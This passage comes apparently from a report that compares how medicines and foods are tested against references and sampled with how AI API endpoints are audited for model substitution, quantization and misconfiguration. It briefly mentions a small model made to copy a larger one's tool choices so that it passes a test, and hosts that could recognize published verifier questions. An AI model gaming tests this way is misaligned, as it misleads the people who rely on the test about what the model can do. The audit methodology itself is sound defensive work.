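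### Reference standards for medicines

A pharmacopoeia is an official collection of quality standards for medicines. Each product's entry lists the tests and limits, and often requires a reference substance, a sample of the pure ingredient that the laboratory measures alongside the product.

WHO's *General guidelines for the establishment, maintenance and distribution of chemical reference substances* describe two levels of reference substance. Laboratories accept the stated content of a primary substance without comparing it with another substance. A secondary substance is for routine work, and its stated content comes from comparison with a primary one. If a result is doubtful or disputed, the laboratory repeats the test with the primary substance. At least three laboratories should test a substance before a body issues it for measuring content.

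WHO advises the maker of a new drug to set aside a batch that can serve as the reference, but a pharmacopoeia commission or an official laboratory normally issues the standard. *About WHO ICRS*, from the European medicine-quality body EDQM, explains that a WHO expert committee adopts each substance in WHO's own collection, and the EDQM prepares and distributes it.

The body that writes a standard doesn't have to judge products. USP, which publishes the US pharmacopoeia, gives official opinions on whether a product complies only in separate verification programs. USP (2026) allows laboratories to use methods other than the official one if they have shown them to be at least as good. But under an older edition of USP's *Testing Practices and Procedures*, only the official method is conclusive in a dispute.

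No tablet contains exactly the stated amount, so the standards set tolerance limits, which differ between medicines. Schäfermann, Hauk and colleagues (2020), in *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases in Western Cameroon*, applied the US limits to 506 samples from Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. These are four of them:

| Tablet | Permitted content, % of declared amount | Share that must dissolve |
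|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 95–105 | 70% |
| Sulfamethoxazole | 93–107 | 70% |
| Hydrochlorothiazide | 90–110 | 60% |
| Penicillin V | 90–120 | 75% |

The researchers also graded the failures, calling a deviation extreme if the content differed from the declared amount by more than 20%. Of the samples, 463 passed, 28 deviated moderately and 15 deviated extremely. Three of the 15 were falsified, meaning that someone had misrepresented what they were. One "penicillin" contained only paracetamol. The other 12 were substandard, meaning that they were authorized products that failed their specifications. An endpoint that serves a different model resembles a falsified medicine, and one with a faulty configuration resembles a substandard one.

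### Screening and confirmation

Full laboratory analysis is slow and expensive, so inspectors often screen samples first. A common tool is the GPHF-Minilab, a portable kit with more than 800 units in 95 countries, according to the review *Field detection devices for screening the quality of medicines*. The inspector dissolves a tablet, puts a drop on a coated plate and lets a solvent carry it along. The position of the spot depends on the ingredient, and its strength on the amount. The inspector compares it with reference spots for 100% and 80% of the declared amount. If it looks weaker than the 80% spot, the sample fails and should go to a laboratory.

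Local researchers screened 451 of the African samples with the Minilab, and Schäfermann and colleagues compared their results with the laboratory's measurements of content:

| Laboratory result | Samples | Failed by the Minilab's spot test |
|---|---|---|
| Declared ingredient missing | 3 | 3 |
| Right ingredient, content more than 20% off | 11 | 3 |
| Right ingredient, smaller deviation outside the limits | 26 | 2 |
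| Content within the limits | 411 | 7 |

The Minilab detected every falsified sample but only eight of the 40 samples with any fault in content, a sensitivity of 20%. The researchers found the other 32 because they sent every sample to the laboratory, whereas inspectors ordinarily send only those that fail the Minilab test.

*Laboratory evaluation of twelve portable devices for medicine quality screening* (Zambrzycki, Caillet et al., 2021) found the same pattern under controlled conditions. Eleven of the twelve devices caught every sample with a wrong or missing ingredient, and the other caught 91.5%. For tablets with 50% or 80% of the declared amount of the ingredient, detection rates ranged from zero to 100%. The Minilab missed one of 21 samples at half strength and 16 of 21 at 80%. A portable liquid chromatograph caught all the diluted samples it tested but also rejected six of 15 genuine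 ones.

Text-based tests also have trouble detecting 8-bit versions of a model, so passing a screening test shouldn't count as confirmation that the provider serves the advertised precision.

The quality of a screening device also depends on its reference. *A comparative study between Near-Infrared (NIR) spectrometer and High-Performance Liquid Chromatography (HPLC)* (Maffioli and Anyakora, 2025) reports a test in Nigeria of a handheld device that compares a tablet's infrared spectrum with an online library of genuine products. The device caught seven of the 62 medicines that failed laboratory analysis and wrongly flagged 48 of the 184 that passed. Only 13% of the flagged medicines were bad, compared with 25% of the whole sample, so inspectors would have found bad medicines more often by picking at random.

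The company that made the device had also collected the genuine samples and built the library. It didn't share the results of this work or the pass thresholds, so the researchers could not check whether the library or the device was at fault.

### Disputed references in food

Honey and olive oil have no single active ingredient to measure. Their composition varies with the plant, the place and the weather, so laboratories compare a sample with a database of products they believe to be authentic. A producer whose product fails can argue that the database is incomplete.

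Olive oil has produced a long dispute of this kind. Campesterol, a plant sterol, makes up a much larger share of the sterols in many seed oils than in olive oil, so a high share suggests that someone has mixed in a cheaper oil. The International Olive Council set the limit at 4% of total sterols, but some genuine oils from Australia and Argentina exceed it because of local olive varieties and climate. Australia adopted a limit of 4.8% in 2011. The higher limit protects honest growers there, but it also lets someone add more seed oil to an olive oil naturally low in campesterol without exceeding the limit.

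Auditors of AI models face the same trade-off when they decide which hardware and software to accept as genuine.

One honey test avoids part of the problem by using the sample as its own reference. Sugar from cane and corn contains slightly more carbon-13 than the nectar of most flowers, so a laboratory can compare the carbon-13 level of the honey with that of its protein, which comes from bees and pollen. A large enough difference suggests added cane or corn syrup. The test works poorly for rice and sugar beet syrups, which became popular adulterants, because their carbon resembles that of nectar.

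### Melamine in milk

The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 is a well-known case of a product made to pass a test. Buyers checked raw milk for protein, usually with a test that measured nitrogen. Protein contains nitrogen in a fairly constant proportion, so the laboratory multiplied the nitrogen content by 6.38 to estimate the protein. This works if nothing else in the milk contains much nitrogen.

Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registers as 0.667 × 6.38 = 4.3 grams of protein. If a trader adds one part water to four parts milk, the protein falls from 32 to 25.6 grams per kilogram. Adding about 1.5 grams of melamine per kilogram of diluted milk brings the test result back to 32.

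Suppliers did this on a large scale, and the milk went into infant formula. Melamine caused kidney stones and kidney failure. By official figures, about 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

The laboratories had measured the nitrogen correctly, but nitrogen was only a proxy for protein. Sellers who know the proxy can supply it without supplying what it stands for. Testing directly for melamine doesn't catch other nitrogen-rich additives. A more general remedy is to separate the protein from the milk first and measure only the protein's nitrogen.

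Benchmark scores and fingerprints are also proxies for the weights. The small Qwen model that learned to copy a larger one's tool choices was made to pass a test, but it failed in new situations. Using several unrelated tests makes substitution harder to hide, because the substitute has to imitate the genuine model on all of them.

### References for open-weight models

Anyone can check a copy of an open-weight model's published weights by its hash. But the same files can produce different outputs in different setups, so a hash isn't a complete reference.

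Wu and colleagues write an advertised claim as

C = (m, ν, q, φ, E)

where m is the model family, ν the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for sampling and serving, and E the behavior of the API, such as the format of tool calls. A usable reference would fix each of these. In practice that means a hash of the weights and a record of the inference software, chat template, precision and default settings. Providers rarely promise all this, so an auditor often has to decide which versions of the claim are acceptable.

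In their Llama audit, Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if

p₁ < α and p₂ < α

where p₁ and p₂ are the p-values of separate tests against the two versions and α is the chosen false positive rate. If the endpoint really serves the 32-bit version, the first test rejects it with probability at most α, so both tests together can't reject it more often than that. The same argument holds for the 16-bit version, and an auditor could extend the rule to further acceptable versions.

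Requiring both tests to flag a substitute lowers the power to detect it. If each test alone would catch a given substitute 70% of the time, both will catch it between 40% and 70% of the time, depending on how often they miss it on the same samples.

The right reference is the model at the precision its developer released, run with the arithmetic the developer recommends. For some newer models, that precision is lower than 16 bits. The official weights of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, are in the 8-bit format FP8, so a host that serves them at 8 bits is serving the original. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in a 4-bit format, and converting them to 16 bits adds no information.

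Running such a reference can be expensive. Wu and colleagues cite Moonshot's deployment guide, which lists 16 GPUs as the smallest setup for Kimi K2 with a long context. Few customers could keep a reference copy running, even though the weights are free.

### References for closed models

For a closed model, an outside auditor has no file to check and must usually rely on the developer's own API. Ventor-QTest assumes that this reference is authentic and that its operator is not colluding with the provider under test. Its error estimates also don't account for changes in the reference over time. An honest reseller could therefore fail if the developer updates the model after the auditor collects the reference answers but before the auditor tests the reseller.

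An auditor can reduce this risk by sending requests to both services in the same hour, in random order, and repeating part of the reference test at the end. If the reference has changed, the auditor should discard the comparison. Dated version names also help, provided the developer doesn't change the model behind each name.

This doesn't help a customer who buys directly from the developer, because the service being tested is also the reference. That customer can only check whether the service changes over time.

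### Moonshot's tests for hosts of Kimi

Moonshot AI built a reference test for other companies that host its models. The first version, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends a host 4,000 requests in which the model can either answer or call a tool, and compares the host's results with those of Moonshot's own API. It reports agreement as an F1 score, which counts a request as a success when both services call a tool.

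The model's decisions are partly random, so even the official API doesn't fully agree with itself. Moonshot ran it several times and set the pass marks a little below the lowest result:

| Model | Official API, average | Official API, lowest | Pass mark | Hosts below it, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76% | 75.81% | 73% | NovitaAI (72.22%), Chutes (68.10%) |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 84% | 82.71% | 80% | Groq (69.52%), Nebius (50.60%) |

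Repeating the official test is a sensible way to measure ordinary variation. But the extra margin of nearly three points looks like a judgment call, and NovitaAI would have passed if Moonshot had set the pass mark one point lower.

The test also measures the share of tool calls that have the correct format. Moonshot's API scored 100% for both models, while Together's version of K2 Thinking scored 84.63%. Moonshot advises hosts to add guided encoding, software that prevents the model from breaking the required format. This is good advice, but a much weaker model could also score 100% with the same software, so the format score is then weak evidence of which weights a host is running.

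A low score doesn't prove substitution either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 with this open-source software. The results were very different from Moonshot's. One possible cause of such differences is that the official API renames the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. A host that loads the right weights but omits this step gives the model different input. The genuine service therefore includes processing that is not in the weights file.

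The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier covers more of the service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company began by investigating reports of odd benchmark scores and traced many to wrong sampling settings. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the required settings. It then runs the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark, two tests with images, the tool-call test and a long coding test. AIME requires long answers, which can expose quantization damage and faults in the key-value cache that short tests miss.

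Moonshot's own API scored 98.4% on AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, and 91.0% and 78.8% on the two image tests. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before customers use the models, and it promises a public leaderboard.

The verifier should be good at finding honest mistakes but is less suited to catching a dishonest host, because Moonshot has published half of the tool-call questions and a host could recognize them. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi itself, so it competes with the companies it ranks. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* offers the tool as help in choosing a provider and also promotes an outside evaluation of Moonshot's own API. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the results, though it doesn't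 make them wrong.

### Token Arena's fidelity score

*Token Arena* uses a more general measure. It compares the token probabilities of an endpoint with those of the developer's API on 1,024 fixed prompts. The fidelity of endpoint e is

F(e) = 100 × (1 − KL_sym / Z)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

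KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so the score uses KL_sym, a symmetrized version that combines both directions. Z is a constant that sets the scale. An endpoint counts as "faithful" if it scores 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 up to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the endpoint gives 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The divergence is 0.0226 in one direction and 0.0236 in the other, an average of 0.023. If Z is 1, the fidelity is 97.7 and the endpoint has "drifted", but if Z is 5, the fidelity is 99.5 and the endpoint is "faithful". The researchers calibrate Z on separate data, so a customer needs to know its value to interpret the thresholds.

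The labels are also stronger than the score can justify, since a hidden system prompt could push an endpoint below 95 without any change to the weights. *Token Arena* handles disclosure better, since it doesn't penalize providers that openly label an endpoint as quantized.

If a developer offers no API of its own, *Token Arena* uses the full-precision endpoint with the highest fidelity as the reference and marks the comparison as weaker. Under this rule, a Cerebras endpoint served as the reference for gpt-oss-120b in the market comparison. The rule is somewhat circular, because measuring fidelity already requires a reference. Running the published weights independently would have been more expensive but easier to defend.

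### How large a difference should count as failure

A tolerance limit has to allow for variation that occurs even when the provider is honest. Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring this variation across a pool of acceptable setups, for example with different GPUs, and flagging only endpoints that fall outside its range. The choice of pool affects how sensitive the check is. For one of their models, a small change in temperature was harder to detect when the pool included two types of GPU.

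How much deviation customers should accept depends on what they use the model for, so honest variation alone doesn't settle it. A fault rate that hardly bothers someone asking single questions can make a long automated task fail most of the time. If 84.63% of tool calls have the right format, as with Together's K2 Thinking, the chance that ten calls in a row all have it is 0.8463¹⁰, or 19%, assuming independent errors and no retries. At SiliconFlow's 98.96%, it is 90%.

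The auditor can then test whether the deviation is smaller than the agreed limit, instead of whether it is zero. In the earlier example, the genuine model answers "7" 60% of the time. Suppose the auditor tolerates anything from 55% to 65%, and an endpoint answers "7" in 58% of 400 trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 63%, so the result is inconclusive. If the share is still 58% after 4,000 trials, the interval narrows to 56.5% to 59.5% and the endpoint passes. An ordinary test of equality would flag this endpoint, because a gap of two points is now unlikely to be chance. Under this rule, a provider can't pass because the auditor collected too little data.

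The auditor probably shouldn't use the same limit for every kind of difference. If the endpoint serves a different model from the one named, the provider has broken its promise even if the scores are equally good. For precision, the limit should depend on what the provider declared, so an endpoint sold as 8-bit should match a sound 8-bit version, not the 16-bit one. For software and hardware differences, the auditor could set limits based on how much the differences affect task performance, and grade failures as moderate or extreme, as medicine testers do.

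### Who could keep the reference

The audits described so far took their reference from the auditors' own copy of the model, the developer's API or, for gpt-oss-120b, another provider. A developer may gain from making rival hosts look bad, and an audit can't catch a provider whose own output is the reference.

For open-weight models, a university or public laboratory could hold an independent reference by running the published files on a private set of prompts and storing the answers and token probabilities. This record would work like a secondary reference substance. Auditors would use it for routine screening without having to run the model themselves, and the laboratory would run the original weights again if there were a dispute. If three laboratories did this on different hardware, their records would also show how much the outputs of genuine copies vary.

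Keeping a reference copy is harder for closed models, because a developer is unlikely to hand over weights that are valuable and easy to copy. The developer could instead place a dated version on attested hardware at an independent laboratory, which could query the model but not read its weights. This version would serve as a reference, like the batch that a drug maker sets aside, but the developer would have to trust the hardware and the laboratory's security.

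A less demanding option is for the developer to keep each dated version available to auditors for a fixed period and to sign the answers its API returns. Auditors could then use the signatures to confirm which answers the API gave on the day of a disputed test, but they could not use them to detect a developer that misrepresents its own model.

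## How should endpoints be sampled?

An auditor's choice of which endpoints to test can change the result as much as the test does. *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines* (Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,274 samples of five medicines tested by a laboratory in Jakarta. Of those samples, 8.2% failed. When the researchers adjusted for how much of each brand Indonesians buy, the failure rate fell to 4.4%.

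### Convenience, random and risk-based sampling

Most medicine surveys have used convenience sampling, in which collectors buy from whichever shops they like. *Guidelines for Field Surveys of the Quality of Medicines* (Newton, Lee and colleagues, 2009) explains that this can bias the result either way, because collectors who hope for a publication or more funding may choose suspicious shops, while those who fear embarrassment may avoid them. A convenience survey can give a first warning of a problem, but it has no meaningful margin of error, and a clean result may be wrong. The API audits described earlier are mostly convenience samples too.

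Random sampling starts with a list of every outlet and gives each one a known chance of selection. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a survey needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

outlets. This number is largest when p is 50%. For a margin of five percentage points it is then 384, which Newton and colleagues give as about 390. Such surveys are expensive, and the list of outlets may leave out unlicensed sellers.

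In risk-based sampling, inspectors go where they expect trouble. Indonesia's medicine regulator uses both random and risk-based sampling. Pisani and colleagues report that in 2021, 3.7% of the 10,980 medicines it sampled at random failed testing, compared with 5.2% of the 2,559 it picked for their importance and likely defects. Targeting found about 40% more failures per test, which helps enforcement. But the 5.2% covers only the products the regulator targeted, so it isn't an estimate of the failure rate across the whole market.

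Kaur and colleagues also ran a convenience survey in Enugu, in which collectors bought one sample of every available brand at 23 outlets. Of the 200 samples, 15.5% were of poor quality, compared with 8.9% of the 1,919 samples that mystery shoppers bought at nearly 280 outlets and 8.5% of the 905 that surveyors bought openly. Buying one of each brand gives a rare brand as much weight as a popular one, which may explain part of the gap.

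Better sampling has also lowered estimates of how much malaria medicine is fake. Earlier reports had suggested that up to a third was. *Fake anti-malarials* (Kaur, Clarke and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that bought about 10,000 samples in six countries, mainly by random sampling. Its researchers found substandard medicines in all six countries but falsified ones in only two, where these made up less than 8% of samples.

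### Lot quality assurance sampling

A regulator often needs to know only whether the share of bad outlets is acceptable. With lot quality assurance sampling, the regulator can check this in far fewer visits than it would take to measure the exact share. The method comes from manufacturing, where inspectors accept or reject a whole batch, or lot, after checking a few items.

In an example from Newton and colleagues, a district is good if at most 5% of its outlets sell poor-quality medicine and bad if at least 20% do. Inspectors visit 38 random outlets and reject the district if more than four sell poor-quality medicine, so they can stop as soon as they find a fifth.

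Newton and colleagues say that this rule has a 5% chance of passing a bad district and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one. A binomial calculation gives nearly the reverse, with a 9.9% chance of passing a district where 20% of outlets are bad and a 4.0% chance of rejecting one where 5% are bad. Rejecting at the fourth bad outlet would lower the chance of passing a bad district to 3.9% but raise the chance of rejecting a good one to 12%. Anyone who borrows the method for APIs should therefore recalculate the threshold first.

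### What a survey should report

Newton and colleagues also proposed a checklist for survey reports, the Medicine Quality Assessment Reporting Guidelines, or MEDQUARG. Its main items carry over to APIs quite easily:

| A medicine survey should report | Equivalent for an API audit |
|---|---|
| Definitions of substandard and falsified | What counts as substitution, quantization or misconfiguration |
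| Sampling design and calculation of sample size | Where the list of endpoints came from, and each one's chance of selection |
| Time and place of collection | Dates, hours and regions of the requests |
| Types of outlet and number of units bought | Types of provider and number of requests per endpoint |
| Who bought the samples, and whether sellers knew | Types of account, and whether the provider knew |
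| Chemical method and its validation | Test, reference version, and error rates on honest endpoints |
| Whether laboratory staff saw the packaging | Whether the people scoring the answers knew the provider's name |

Researchers have been slow to adopt the guidelines. *Substandard and falsified antibiotics* (Zabala, Bellingham and colleagues, 2022) checked 82 surveys of antibiotics against the full 26-item checklist. The surveys reported 11 of the items on average, and only eight explained how the researchers had selected outlets and decided on the sample size. Eight of the 54 surveys published after the guidelines reported using them.

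Newton and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of medicine samples that are bad and the share of outlets that sell them. Half of a district's bad medicine may come from one shop or be split evenly among ten. An API audit should likewise report results by both provider and endpoint.

### The estimate that one in ten medicines fails

The best-known figure on medicine quality comes from WHO's *A study on the public health and socioeconomic impact* (2017). It pooled 100 papers and a large database, which together covered 48,218 samples from 88 countries. Of these samples, 5,094 failed, and WHO put the failure rate in low- and middle-income countries at approximately 10.5%. The rate varied a great deal with the method:

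| Group | Samples | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11,300 | 19.5% |
| Convenience sampling | 36,918 | 7.8% |
| Laboratory test by liquid chromatography | 19,809 | 15.6% |
| Minilab screening kit | 20,010 | 5.0% |

Random samples failed more often than convenience samples, the opposite of what happened in Enugu. This doesn't show that random sampling finds more bad medicine, because the groups also differed in their countries, medicines and laboratory tests. More than a third of the convenience samples came from the database, which holds samples that regulators collected. The overall failure rate of 10.5% depends on the mix of studies. It would probably have been higher for the same medicines if more researchers had used liquid chromatography instead of the Minilab.

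WHO called this a failure rate of tested samples and wrote that it could not extrapolate to rich countries, which supplied only 178 samples. *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the WHO study for the claim that about 10% of all medicines globally are substandard or falsified.

WHO also multiplied the failure rate by medicine sales of nearly $300 billion to get a possible $30.5 billion spent on bad medicine each year. This assumes that bad medicines sell as well as good ones, which was not the case in Indonesia. Pisani and colleagues gave each sample the weight

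w = (brand's share of market volume) / (brand's share of samples)

In Pisani and colleagues' study of five medicines, the antibiotic cefixime made up 15.3% of the samples but only 3.7% of the market, so after adjusting for market size, each cefixime sample counted about a quarter as much as the average sample. Cefixime had the highest failure rate, at 19%. Unregulated online sellers supplied 14.6% of the samples but only 0.0022% of sales. Pisani and colleagues found one other study that adjusted for market size, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the adjustment lowered the failure rate from 27.2% to 1.3%.

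They call it misleading to combine the results of dissimilar studies, and the newer African review supports that view. Rusatira and colleagues pooled 123 studies and got a failure rate of 17.9%, but an estimated 97.8% of the variation between studies (the I² statistic) reflected real differences instead of chance. Country averages ranged from about 5% in Tanzania to 29% in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and smaller studies tended to report higher rates. In one large set of malaria medicines, narrowing the permitted content from 85–115% to 90–110% of the declared amount also raised the share of substandard combination treatments from 12.1% to 30.6%.

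Leaving out studies with low MEDQUARG scores raised the average only slightly, to 18.2%. Clear reporting lets readers see how studies differ, but it doesn't make them comparable. These reviews are good evidence that poor-quality medicine is a widespread problem, but not of how much of it patients take.

### Horse meat and honey

Repeating a survey can show a trend even if neither round gives an accurate market rate. The European Commission reports that EU countries carried out more than 7,000 tests in early 2013, after horse meat was discovered in products sold as beef. These included DNA tests, in which 4.6% of samples contained horse meat, and tests for the veterinary painkiller phenylbutazone. In the 2014 round, it reports, 0.61% of 2,622 DNA tests were positive.

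FoodNavigator's *EU horsemeat testing shows improvement* (2014) adds that the 16 positive results came from seven countries and each country took between 10 and 150 samples, depending on its size. The fall is far too large to be chance, and since the two rounds used equivalent tests, it probably reflects a real improvement. But 0.61% is not the share of Europe's beef products that contained horse meat, because the largest countries took at most 15 times as many samples as the smallest, although some have more than 100 times as many people.

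The EU honey study published in 2023 is even less suitable for estimating a market rate. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested only imported honey and found 46% of 320 samples suspicious. If imports made up 40% of the honey on sale and all the rest were genuine, 46% of imports would be about 18% of the market. A suspicious result also does not prove fraud, because honey tests depend on disputed references. An audit of shadow APIs is likewise a poor basis for estimating a market rate, because it covers only a part of the market that people already distrust.

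### How many endpoints to test

The calculation works as it did for tells in the answers of a single endpoint. If a share π of the endpoints in a large market is bad, the chance that a random sample of n endpoints includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − π)^n

If 10% of endpoints are bad, an auditor needs to sample 29 for a 95% chance of including at least one bad endpoint. But no test catches every bad endpoint. In a controlled test in Zhang and colleagues' shadow API study, Model Equality Testing caught about 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of genuine models. At that detection rate, each sampled endpoint has an 8.1% chance of being both bad and caught, so the auditor needs 36 endpoints for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad endpoint.

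An auditor who used this test on 36 honest endpoints would have an 82% chance of flagging at least one. The calculation therefore only makes sense if "finding" a bad endpoint means confirming it with a better test.

It also assumes that endpoints are independent. Suppose the 36 endpoints belong to six providers, and each provider cheats on all its models or on none. The sample then gives only six independent draws, so if a tenth of providers cheat, the chance of including a cheating provider is only 47%. Spreading the sample over many providers is more informative than testing every model from a few.

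If none of the endpoints fails, the same formula gives an upper limit for π. Setting (1 − π)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives approximately

π = 3 / n

After 100 endpoints without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the market is bad, or 3.7% if the test catches only 81%. Small samples can rule out very little. In the horse-meat survey, a country with ten clean samples could still have had horse meat in up to 26% of its products. (The exact formula gives 26%, while 3/n gives 30%, because the approximation is poor for small samples.)

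### What a flag is worth

The share of flagged endpoints that are truly bad, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common bad endpoints are. If s is the power of the test and f its false positive rate, then

PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With a power of 81% and a false positive rate of 4.7%, the result is:

| Share of endpoints that are bad | Share of flagged endpoints that are bad |
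|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 81% |

A flag therefore means much more in a risky part of the market than at well-run providers, even if the test results are identical.

When few endpoints are bad, the flagged ones need a confirmatory test. Suppose this second test catches 95% of bad endpoints and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 5% of all endpoints are bad, nearly 99% of those that fail both tests would be bad, provided the tests err independently. But an unusual chat template could trigger both tests. If half of the honest endpoints flagged by the first test always failed the second for a reason like this, only 63% of the endpoints that failed both would be bad. The second test should therefore work differently from the first, and the auditor should also ask the provider about its setup.

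An auditor who needs only the overall rate, and not the names of the offenders, can correct for the test's errors:

π̂ = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the test flags 8.5% of endpoints, the estimate is (0.085 − 0.047) / (0.81 − 0.047), or 5%. The correction works only if f is right for the endpoints in the sample. If honest resellers' system prompts raise the actual false positive rate to 8.5%, the same result is compatible with nobody cheating.

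Test errors also affect lot quality assurance sampling, which could help decide whether a gateway's whole catalog is acceptable. With 38 endpoints and the rule from the medicine example, false alarms would make a gateway with 5% bad endpoints fail 22% of the time instead of 4%. Confirming every flag would remove the false alarms but not the misses. A gateway with 20% bad endpoints would then pass 24% of the time instead of 10%, so the auditor would need to sample more than 38 endpoints.

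### The list and the strata

Medicine surveys are small mainly because laboratory work is expensive, but screening an API is cheap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* estimated €120 per test, which puts the cost of the 2,622 horse-meat tests of 2014 at about €315,000. An auditor could screen all 813 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues found on OpenRouter for about $4,000, at $5 each. But even if every endpoint served the advertised model, a false positive rate of 4.7% would produce about 38 flags to follow up. Sampling is therefore most useful for confirmatory tests, repeated tests, and services that are hard to find, all of which cost more.

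A gateway's catalog is a good starting point for a list of endpoints, but it leaves out shadow APIs and providers that sell only directly. An auditor can look for both in public code, as Zhang and colleagues did, and on price-comparison sites and online marketplaces.

Two separately compiled lists can also show roughly how many services are missing. If one list has 40 services, another has 30, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so about ten are on neither. This estimate is probably too low, since well-known services are likely to appear on both lists.

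The auditor can then divide the list into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each. Provider type is the obvious basis for the groups, because large cloud companies, specialist hosts and anonymous resellers probably have very different failure rates. Within each type, the auditor should include cheap and expensive offers, and popular, obscure and newly released models. New releases deserve extra attention because providers may still be fixing their software.

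Sampling should compare each endpoint's price with what the developer or other hosts charge for the same model. It is reasonable to suspect endpoints with low prices, but the sample should still include expensive ones. Pisani and colleagues found no relationship between price and quality in Indonesian medicines.

### Weighting by traffic

The results also need weights. Suppose an auditor tests 60 endpoints of each type in this invented market:

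| Type of provider | Endpoints in the market | Share of traffic | Bad endpoints among the 60 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 200 | 70% | 0 |
| Specialist hosts | 600 | 28% | 3 |
| Unofficial resellers | 200 | 2% | 24 |

Of the 180 endpoints tested, 27 (15%) are bad. Weighting each type by its number of endpoints gives an estimate that 11% of the market's endpoints are bad. Weighting by traffic gives 0.28 × 5% + 0.02 × 40%, so bad endpoints handle 2.2% of traffic, assuming that within each type they are as busy as good ones. The 11% would matter to a customer choosing an endpoint at random, and the 2.2% would matter to a regulator estimating total harm.

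The traffic figure is also the least certain. Even if sixty endpoints tested at the cloud companies are all clean, up to 5% of those companies' endpoints could still be bad, and these could account for 3.5% of all traffic, more than the entire estimate. An auditor who wants to measure harm to customers precisely should therefore test more of the busiest endpoints, even if they seem trustworthy, while one who wants to catch as many cheats as possible should concentrate on resellers. A program that needs to do both could devote about four-fifths of its tests to the random sample, as Indonesia's regulator did, and publish the two sets of results separately.

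Reliable traffic data may be hard to get. Zhang and colleagues chose their models from OpenRouter's public usage ranking, but that ranking covers only requests that pass through OpenRouter. Without better data, an auditor can publish results under several plausible sets of traffic weights.

### Repeating the tests

An endpoint's behavior may depend on the customer's region as well as on the hour and the account. For example, most of the researchers who use shadow APIs work in places such as China, where developers restrict access, so an audit that sends every request from the United States may not measure the service they get. The auditor can assign hours, regions and accounts to endpoints at random, and test some endpoints from two regions or accounts in the same hour to see whether the region or account matters.

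When the number of test sessions is fixed, testing each endpoint more often means testing fewer endpoints. Suppose an auditor can run 240 sessions, a tenth of endpoints substitute another model a quarter of the time, and the test makes no errors. Testing 240 endpoints once each would catch six of the substituting endpoints on average, while testing 60 endpoints four times each, at random times, would catch about four. But a single session misses 75% of the substituting endpoints in the sample, and four sessions miss only 32%. Testing more endpoints is therefore better for surveying a market, while repeating tests is better for deciding whether to trust a particular endpoint.

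A passed test also becomes weaker evidence over time. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs and found 0.8 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes come at random times, an auditor who accepts a 10% chance that an endpoint has changed since its last test would have to retest about every 48 days at Chutes and every 17 days at Fireworks. Pisani and colleagues suggest a full medicine survey every four or five years, with targeted tests in between. Few AI models stay on the market that long, so surveys of APIs would have to be much more frequent.

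Testing the same endpoints each round shows trends most clearly, but Newton and colleagues warn that shopkeepers who are observed repeatedly will probably notice and change their behavior. A compromise is to replace half of the sample each round. If the retained endpoints start to do better than the new ones, their providers may have recognized the audit.

### An endpoint is not a tablet

An endpoint can change between two requests, so an auditor can store its answers but not the model that produced them. With medicines, several people can test the same purchase, because a tablet changes little between the shop and the laboratory. In the Enugu study, Kaur and colleagues analyzed tablets in London and sent others from the same packets to two laboratories in Atlanta.

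A medicine that fails a screening test and then passes in the laboratory was probably flagged by mistake, but an endpoint's behavior can change between tests. If an endpoint fails on Monday and passes on Friday, the first result may have been a false alarm, or the provider may have corrected a mistake or be cheating only some of the time. The auditor should therefore start the confirmatory test within minutes of a flag, and repeat it later to see whether the fault lasts. For open-weight models, a second laboratory can also check the original evidence by scoring the saved answers.

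Endpoints also don't come in batches. An inspector who finds a bad tablet can recall others with the same batch number, but a bad answer does not show which other answers came from the same model, since the provider may have sent the next request to a different server. But one faulty software update can affect all of a provider's models at once, so an auditor who confirms a fault in one endpoint should test the provider's others immediately.

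## What would make honest service pay?

Even a very accurate test won't deter a provider that saves more by cheating than it loses when an auditor catches it. The saving is easiest to estimate for quantization, because it comes from using less memory and time on the same hardware.

### What a provider saves

The Chinese developer Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM 5.2 in the 8-bit format FP8. According to *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, an audit from August 2026, one host needed about 744 gigabytes for each FP8 copy and 420 gigabytes for each copy in the 4-bit format FP4. A server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs can hold one FP8 copy or two FP4 copies.

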